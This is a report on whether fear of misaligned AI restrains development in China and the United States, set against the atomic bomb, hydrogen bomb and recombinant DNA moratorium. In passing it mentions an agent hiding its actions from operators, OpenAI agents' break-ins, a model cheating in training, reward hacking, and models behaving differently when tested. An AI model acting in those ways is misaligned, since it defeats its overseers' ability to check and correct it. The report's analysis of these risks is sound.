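Chinese officials call for AI to be "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) far more often than they mention loss of control (失控, *shikong*). Arcesati notes that "control" in these texts can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean control of the machine itself. Each meaning suggests a different policy:

| Meaning of "controllable" | Example of a failure | Likely effect on the pace of AI |
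|---|---|---|
| The Party controls content and companies | A chatbot accurately describes the 1989 Tiananmen killings | Slower public launches, with little effect on training |
| China controls its own supplies | The United States cuts off advanced chips | Faster development at home |
| Owners keep intruders out | A foreign spy takes over a power company's AI | Slower use in sensitive places |
| People control the machine | An agent hides its actions from its operators | Possibly slower training |

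Calls for controllable AI bear on whether fear of misalignment restrains the government only if they mean keeping the AI itself under control. Controlling its political output is a separate matter, because a chatbot that describes the Tiananmen killings has done what its user asked, while an agent that conceals its actions could pass any test of its politics. If the speaker means AI that runs on Chinese chips, the call may even be a reason to develop AI faster.

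Xi's July speech seems to use several of these meanings together. He asked for laws and warning systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and to keep AI under human control. He also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, and Arcesati thinks this may show concern about flaws in the models themselves. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as researchers elsewhere understand it. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, defined human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power, so that people who let an obedient AI do all their thinking would also have lost control.

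The Party has accepted economic losses to keep political control. In November 2020, regulators stopped a share sale by the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the world's largest. Because the Party values control so highly, it has an obvious reason to fear AI that nobody controls. It could order its companies to stop training AI more easily than an American president could, but so far it has not used that power.

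### What the rules require

The most direct official treatment of loss of control is in the nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the first version, from 2024, named AI escaping human control as an extreme scenario. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the work, and two bodies under it published the result. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework may preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Trump.

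China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern what services tell the public, rather than misalignment. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulations require them to uphold "core socialist values". Under a supporting technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. These rules can delay a launch, but they exempt developers who do not offer their systems to the public. A company can therefore train the most capable model in China and let its own researchers use it without passing the assessment.

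Official tests are slowly coming to cover more risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, designed a benchmark to cover topics such as a model's "appeal for power". But ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, found that the update for early 2025 reported only hallucination (invented facts). All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the institute has since added frontier risks, and that the main standards body has set up a working group on AI safety. Several agencies also warned about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted in DigiChina that models' capabilities would be tested more before release.

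Loss of control still ranks fairly low. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese regulators concentrate on content rather than loss of control, and that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance. A state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same issue describes a senior legal scholar's proposal to give the central government authority to pause AI systems that pose existential risks, during development as well as deployment. If adopted, this would be the clearest legal basis for restraint in either country, but Geopolitechs warns that much of China's academic debate about AI has limited influence on policy.

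### What the government is paying for

China's economic plans call for faster adoption of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) cites the opinions, among several other documents, as evidence of Beijing's ambitions for key technologies. The Party's proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) called for carrying out AI Plus in full. The government also set up its third national semiconductor fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

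AI Plus is mainly about using AI, and a country can put AI in every factory without racing to build superintelligence, so the plan's targets are weaker evidence of a race than they look. But they create demand for better models, and a minister who must meet a 2027 target has little reason to welcome a pause.

Because of American export controls, Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips than their American rivals. They may therefore be training more slowly than they would like, whatever they think of the danger, so slow training in China is very weak evidence of fear about misaligned AI.

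### Open weights and one delayed release

Chinese companies give away models that American companies would keep to themselves. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a well-known ranking of models for building websites and apps, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking.

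Publishing a model's weights is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the releases of Kimi K3 and two other leading models that Chinese officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Officials also see benefits. Open models get round American limits on computing, create customers for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards abroad, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The foundation thinks Beijing may introduce stricter rules for riskier models.

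The nearest Chinese equivalent to the American delays is the company Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) presented the model in mid-August as a sign that Chinese laboratories were advancing while some American ones slowed down. Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company also held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai was competing with Moonshot at the time, and it gave up some of the attention that an immediate open release would have brought. Its stated fear was hacking, so the delay shows restraint over misuse, as Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

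Chinese developers have made promises too. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the international commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which include not developing or deploying a model if they cannot reduce its severe risks to an acceptable level. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that December, but these are more general and do not specify any danger that would require a halt. More recently, according to Concordia AI, ByteDance has created a safety department, Moonshot has made Kimi less useful for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking by agents. DeepSeek's work addresses misalignment, but there is no sign that it delayed a model.

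By late October 2026 China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI did not expect to end open-weight releases. When such controls were still a rumour, Arcesati wondered whether they would come from concern about alignment or from a wish to stop Chinese know-how leaking abroad. Export controls suit the second purpose much better, because keeping a misaligned model in China does not make it safer.

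### "A Cold War playbook"

Beijing treated the American calls for a slowdown mainly as proposals about China. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Neither response addressed whether AI might escape control.

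Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked Castillo and Chan, if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could answer that a lead gives American companies time to be careful, but to the Chinese government that lead looks like the purpose of the plan rather than a way to make AI safer.

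The mathematics of races gives the suspicion some support. The worked example assumed evenly matched rivals. If China's chance of winning a slow race is only q, going fast against a slow rival is worthwhile whenever the added risk of catastrophe is below (1 − q)(1 − b), where b is the value of a rival's victory. With b at 0.8, the threshold rises from 10% for evenly matched rivals to 16% for a country with a one in five chance. This assumes that the country would win if it hurried, which overstates its chances. Still, a country that is behind must fear catastrophe more before it accepts a slowdown, unless the agreement also gives it something, such as chips.

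Chinese academics had made a fuller case against Anthropic's earlier call, in June, for a way to pause AI worldwide. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the call came three days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation of about $965 billion, and that the company released Claude Fable 5 five days later. It adds that a pause would protect the leader by raising barriers to new entrants. The five researchers also object that laboratories can train in secret, that the technology might pass through several generations while diplomats negotiate, and that thousands of start-ups and universities would remain outside any agreement.

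The last of these objections is weak, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. The objection about secrecy is stronger, and Anthropic had made it too. The most notable point is the political conclusion that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. Here Chinese scholars apply Scott Bessent's argument about China to every state.

Other Chinese experts want limited cooperation. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical safety work alongside competition. In Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a Tsinghua scholar calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommends narrower steps such as joint exercises and exchanges on testing. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. Players in RAND's game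 about a robot insurgency faced a very similar problem.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, the first since a meeting in May 2024. At their Washington summit in September they agreed to hold the next exchange in November and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI".

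The published wording commits each side to talk and to create the channel, but not to slow training, test a model or report any particular kind of incident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes the Chinese account of the whole summit as a single page, light on details. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

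Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). This agenda is more promising than the obligations, because the two governments are unlikely to agree on when to stop training a dangerous model if they can't agree on what one looks like.

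### Is it true that "the Chinese won't pause"?

The evidence supports Bessent if he meant that China will not stop alone. Xi wants superiority in AI, and no Chinese official quoted here has offered to slow down first. The state is paying for chips and setting targets for AI's use, and Chinese companies kept releasing powerful models in the summer when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training.

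Nobody has tested whether China would pause if the United States did too. Neither government is known to have proposed a joint halt to the other, and Trump ruled out an American slowdown in the week he met Xi. China's conduct could mean that its government sees little danger and would race in any case, or that it would pause if the United States did but assumes, with good reason, that the United States has already chosen not to. Xi's statements about loss of control make the second reading somewhat more plausible than it was in 2024, but he has not yet given up anything that would confirm it.

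Nothing in the record supports the claim that fear of misaligned AI spurs China to develop AI faster. Chinese officials accuse the United States of containment and monopoly. They do not say that China must build AI first because American companies will lose control of theirs, even though the break-ins by OpenAI's agents gave them an easy opportunity to say so.

The evidence for all of this is thinner than the evidence for the United States. Outsiders usually see only official summaries of what Xi tells the Politburo, and scholars who disagree with policy have to be careful how they say so. Translation adds uncertainty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When the head of the Ministry of State Security calls for a system to manage AI's *anquan* risks, he may be thinking of runaway agents, foreign spies or both. The American record also depends heavily on leaks,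 lawsuits and companies' admissions, which are much rarer in China. If DeepSeek had undone three days of training because a model was cheating, as Anthropic did, the rest of the world might well not know.

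## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

Historians may wait decades to read what Chinese and American leaders said in private about AI, but the records of the first nuclear weapons are mostly open. They show that American and British scientists kept working on an atomic bomb after Germany was no longer competing to build one. Less than five years later, the US government's senior scientific advisers opposed developing a hydrogen bomb, but President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

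### A race with a rival that had stopped

The atomic bomb project began with fear that Germany would build such a weapon. In August 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. It warned that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible, hinted that Germany was interested, and urged the government to support research. Szilard and six colleagues at the University of Chicago later wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that "the main motivation" for working on so large a scale was knowing that German scientists were working on the weapon for a government without scruples.

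This resembles the spur claim, but the scientists feared that Hitler would use a bomb, not that German physicists would lose control of one.

If the United States was rushing to build an atomic bomb only because Germany might build one first, it should have slowed down when that threat disappeared. By late 1944, American intelligence officers in Strasbourg had found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. The American-led Manhattan Project still continued at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb on 16 July, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

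Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, sailed home on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat told Sherwin in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* that fear of the Germans was "the only reason" he had worked on the bomb.

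Rotblat's doubts had begun that March. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words. If Rotblat understood him correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival while most of the project's scientists were still worrying about Germany.

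Rotblat also lists reasons why others stayed, none of which depends on the threat of a German bomb. The most common was curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and put off any debate until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he added that some colleagues meant to wait for the test and then perhaps leave. Rotblat gave these accounts decades later, after a long campaign against nuclear weapons, and may have judged his colleagues harshly.

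Secrecy explains part of why Rotblat left the project and the others stayed. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, so they had evidently not heard what Rotblat had heard. Security officers also forbade him to tell anyone at Los Alamos why he was leaving. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure could not persuade anyone else to follow.

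After Germany surrendered, fear of a German bomb could no longer have motivated anyone on the project. According to CERN Courier, it was also common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make one. By then the project had other purposes, and it continued partly because it was already under way.

### What the Chicago scientists asked for

The Franck Report of 11 June 1945, the best-known protest by scientists during the war, opposed a surprise attack on Japan but not the building of the bomb. It proposed that the United States first demonstrate the weapon in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American proposal to ban the weapon. The report estimated that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested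 its first atomic bomb four years later, in August 1949.

The Franck Report argued that the Soviet government would dread nuclear war too, and that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of a ban. This describes a stag hunt, in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same. The report did not propose to rely on trust alone, and suggested that inspectors ration uranium or account for every pound of it.

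The Franck Report advised delaying even a demonstration if an agreement looked unlikely, so that rivals would start late and America could widen its lead. Fear of an arms race therefore led the scientists to recommend restraint in using and revealing the bomb, but faster production if diplomacy failed. The government did not take the advice. Ten days earlier, its advisory committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017).

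### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

Rotblat and the Chicago group feared what governments would do with a bomb that worked as designed. The Manhattan Project's closest parallel to an uncontrollable AI was the possibility that one explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Light nuclei can release energy by fusing, but their electric charges repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed. A fission bomb heats the air around it to millions of degrees. If that made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat the next layer of air enough to fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

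A fusion reaction in air dies out if radiation carries energy away faster than fusion supplies it. Each pair of nitrogen nuclei that fuses can release 17.7 million electronvolts, which goes into fast-moving particles that heat their surroundings. The hot nuclei also share energy with the electrons around them, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes.

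Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist, raised the danger that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere at a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head Los Alamos, took it seriously enough to travel by train to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the journey to 1943, but 1942 fits the Berkeley meeting better.) Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos, which Bethe said settled the question before the first test.

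The surviving report, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dates from 1946, a year after that test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than theory suggested. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that even under this assumption, the air would still lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, which mattered because Teller wanted to build much bigger bombs. In their summary, they concluded cautiously that no self-sustaining reaction "is likely to be started" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). They also asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and they had little experimental data.

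Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the 1945 test. Scientists at Oak Ridge, a laboratory in Tennessee, measured this in the early 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. One of them later said that nobody had told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the numbers.

### Three in a million

A popular story holds that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. After interviewing him, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

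Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. The threshold is therefore poor evidence of how the Manhattan Project made decisions. Bethe's certainty seems justified now, but the wording of 1946 was more cautious.

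None of these accounts records any delay. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue the work while they calculated the risk. Doing both was easy in 1942, because the first explosion was three years away. Waiting for the Oak Ridge measurements would have been a real sacrifice, but physicists who trusted the theory saw no need to do so.

This only weakly supports the claim that fear had no effect, because the fear led to a calculation that removed it. Restraint would have been tested only if the calculation had given a bad result while the project's leaders still expected a German bomb. Compton's remark about slavery suggests that he would have stopped, but if he made it at all, he did so long after both dangers had passed.

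Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was also told that a chain reaction might turn the earth into a glowing star, and was not pleased. Germany never made a serious attempt to build a bomb, but Nautilus attributes this to German physicists' doubts that they could finish one in time to affect the war.

### The committee that said no

Teller's bigger weapon was the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use a fission bomb to set off fusion in a form of hydrogen. Los Alamos gave it low priority during the war because of technical problems and the urgency of the atomic bomb, not because anyone there objected. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi both recommended in 1944 that the United States pursue it in peacetime. Nautilus reports that Bethe thought it "a terrible thing" but worked on it because he assumed that German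 scientists had had the same idea.

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led some officials to demand a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for their view. Their committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs, and adding cheap fuel could make it bigger without limit. The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce it.

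Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, thought the Super "should never be produced". They wrote that it could become a weapon of genocide and that its existence would be an intolerable threat to the future of the human race. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs. They also thought the United States could set an example by holding back, and so place some limit on war.

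Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but their support for renouncing it was conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others would probably detect the test.

These advisers thought they would lose fairly little by giving up the Super. In December one of the six, Lee DuBridge, calculated that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would destroy only about 100 times the area, and that about 30 atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. Producing the material for one Super would mean making eight fewer atomic bombs. Counting the other resources needed, the Super would be only two to three times as efficient at destroying a given area. While opposing the Super, the committee recommended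 making more fission bombs and developing smaller ones for the battlefield. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers moved computing to other models when the company restricted Astra in August 2026.

### "Intolerable"

The committee's opponents could concede that the Super was terrible and still argue for building it. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent three written questions to a colleague, the physicist Henry Smyth. The first two were whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon and whether it might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. The third was whether the United States could then risk being without one. Smyth replied, "I don't know," and asked whether the country could risk the international situation that it had helped to create.

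Strauss told Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. Senator Brien McMahon, who led the pressure from Congress, saw no moral difference between one hydrogen bomb that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. He would have given up the weapon only in exchange for an enforceable system of control.

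Their reasoning is close to Scott Bessent's 2026 remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Teller had already stated the opening premise of the trusted-builder argument in a 1945 letter to Fermi, writing that if the bomb was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it".

The committee seemed to be winning at first, when the Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against the Super in November. But Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose advice Truman trusted, was unconvinced after talking to Oppenheimer. "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" he asked, as a colleague remembered it. Truman barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the weapon in public, so its best-informed opponents could not reply publicly when senators and other scientists called for it.

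On 31 January 1950 Acheson and two other officials recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, one of them reluctantly. Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein judge his decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, the mood of Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson.

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

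### Could restraint have worked?

Oppenheimer told a colleague in October 1949 that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. The Soviet record contradicts at least the second part of this prediction. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's main designers, had joined the research in 1948, and he wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and carried on either way.

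Restraint could still have been safe, even if Moscow did not copy it. The physicist Herbert York, who had been the first director of America's second weapons laboratory, argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee was basically right. The dates of the tests give this view some support:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet atomic bomb |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman approves the Super |
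| 1 November 1952 | First American hydrogen explosion |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet test of a bomb powered partly by fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | Largest American hydrogen test |
| 22 November 1955 | First full Soviet hydrogen bomb |

The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to its first hydrogen explosion. If it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken just as long, it would have succeeded in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union. It would have had a large stock of atomic bombs throughout. The Soviet programme might also have moved more slowly without an American bomb to catch up with.

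That calculation assumes the Americans would have worked as fast after a late start and Moscow could not have exploited the gap. The Joint Chiefs would have found even a six-month gap intolerable. Galison and Bernstein also point to a weakness in the committee's case. Six members thought the United States could safely do without the hydrogen bomb whatever Moscow did. Fermi and Rabi implied that it would need one if the Soviet Union had one, and neither group explained why the other was wrong.

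York's argument that restraint would have been safe is stronger than the argument that Moscow would have reciprocated. Galison and Bernstein's verdict that the decision was politically inevitable is compatible with both, since an inevitable decision can still be a mistake. Washington never offered the Fermi–Rabi pledge, which was the best available test of Soviet intentions. Judging by Sakharov's account, Stalin would probably have refused it or cheated. A refusal would have done the United States little harm, and cheating would have required exploding a bomb, which American instruments could probably have detected.

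### What carries over to AI

The atomic bomb project shows that work begun out of fear can continue after the fear has passed. By 1945 the project had a large staff, a budget to justify and a new enemy, and many of its scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work. An AI company founded to beat a careless rival will acquire similar reasons to continue. Its investors, for example, would still expect a return if the rival became careful.

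Restraint was easier for the United States in 1949 than it may be for a country worried about advanced AI. The United States had atomic bombs to fall back on, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence might have no weaker system that could counter a rival's. The hydrogen bomb also had to be tested in an explosion too big to hide, and the committee thought that no smaller experiment could show whether it worked. Developers can train and use an AI model inside a data centre without doing anything so easy to detect.

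In another respect AI should make restraint easier. A hydrogen bomb is a weapon its owner controls, and the committee feared how it would be used. A state could therefore dread the bomb and still want to own one. Misaligned AI also threatens its owner, so a government that believed in the danger would have less to gain from winning the race to build it. The only nuclear danger of this kind was ignition of the atmosphere, and most physicists had stopped worrying about that long before anyone had to decide whether to explode a bomb.

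In a 1946 article reprinted as Bethe (2020), Bethe called public concern about chain reactions in air and water "very well taken", but wrote that physicists could settle the matter by calculation, using existing nuclear theory. They knew which reactions to consider, and where they were unsure, they could assume whatever made disaster more likely. Teller, who had raised the alarm, could check the result and change his mind.

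Even good physicists miscalculated the power of the hydrogen test of March 1954. They expected it to release the energy of four to six million tons of TNT, but it released about fourteen million, according to a newspaper report cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. They had underestimated how much one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute. The ignition calculation was safer because it allowed for a much larger error, and because experiments later checked its main assumption.

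Developers have no comparable calculation for misalignment, because they cannot specify a quantity that must stay below some limit for an AI system to remain under control. Tests help, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Estimates of the danger are therefore personal judgements. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is over 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. No calculation can prove his estimate to a chief executive who wants to start the next training run, or refute it as Bethe refuted Teller.

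## Biological weapons and genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, some biologists who had begun to fear their own experiments stopped work until they knew more. They could not rule out the danger by calculation, as Bethe had when he showed that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air. A germ that escapes from a laboratory is also a closer parallel to loss of control over AI than an atomic bomb is, because it can multiply without help and its makers cannot retrieve it.

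### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1974 they had put genes from frogs and fruit flies into bacteria, which copied the foreign DNA as they multiplied. Some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after a colleague objected.

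In April 1974 Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the danger. Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July. It asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had assessed the hazards. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Other work could continue. In the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg says people call the letter a moratorium, but its signatories realised that not every experiment was dangerous.

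Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) called for physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including some with DNA from very dangerous germs, would have to wait.

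In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded. It began to loosen the rules in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that the work was much safer than people had feared, and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. The moratorium and the rules together probably delayed the research by two or three years at most. Some of that delay was avoidable, because the 1976 rules had no clear procedure for revising them.

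The moratorium does well on the four tests. Berg and his colleagues named the danger of their own experiments as the reason, they gave up work they wanted to do, and they acted soon after the danger became apparent. No laboratory is known to have violated the moratorium. The motives at Asilomar were more mixed, because lawyers there warned the scientists that they might be liable for accidents.

Several things made the moratorium easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on a handful of public funders that could withdraw their grants. Nobody knew of a military rival. Laboratories also lost little by waiting seven months, because they had nothing to sell yet. But Stanford applied to patent the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first big company to use it, opened in 1976. A similar moratorium a few years later would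 have required investors to give up revenue.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Regulation of Science*, from the history of the NIH rules, that scientists can regulate themselves effectively. But the rules covered scientists who worked in the open. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and Soviet weapons laboratories later engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, a kind of work the 1974 letter had asked everyone to postpone.

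### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would stop developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, whatever other countries did. It would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things make.

Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Taken at face value, his statement expresses fear of his own country's technology. But *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's book on the American programme, calls the threat of global plagues a "red herring". None of the germs in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started an epidemic.

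Biological weapons were still unpredictable, because the wind could carry germs to the wrong place and victims would take days to fall ill. That unpredictability might frighten a government, but it also makes the weapons unreliable, and a general could reject them for that reason without fearing them.

Biological weapons also added little to the American nuclear arsenal, although US field trials had shown that they could kill on an enormous scale. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled asking whether the country should keep some to deter an attack. Nixon replied that if anyone used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". The review suggests that American planners were more worried about poor countries acquiring biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". If so, the United States had a selfish reason to discourage everyone from making them.

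Regis also suggests that an accident influenced Nixon. In 1968 an open-air test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed 3,000 sheep. But the test used nerve gas, a chemical weapon, so the accident better explains public anger about military testing than Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons.

Low military value is therefore the better explanation for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons in 1969, although fear may have made the decision easier. Truman had rejected a similar argument against the hydrogen bomb, but the military made a much weaker case for biological weapons.

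Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme is surprisingly good evidence that caution can last when a rival presses on. In 1980 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the ban on biological weapons, but it did not restart its own programme. It could risk keeping its promise because it still had nuclear weapons.

### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

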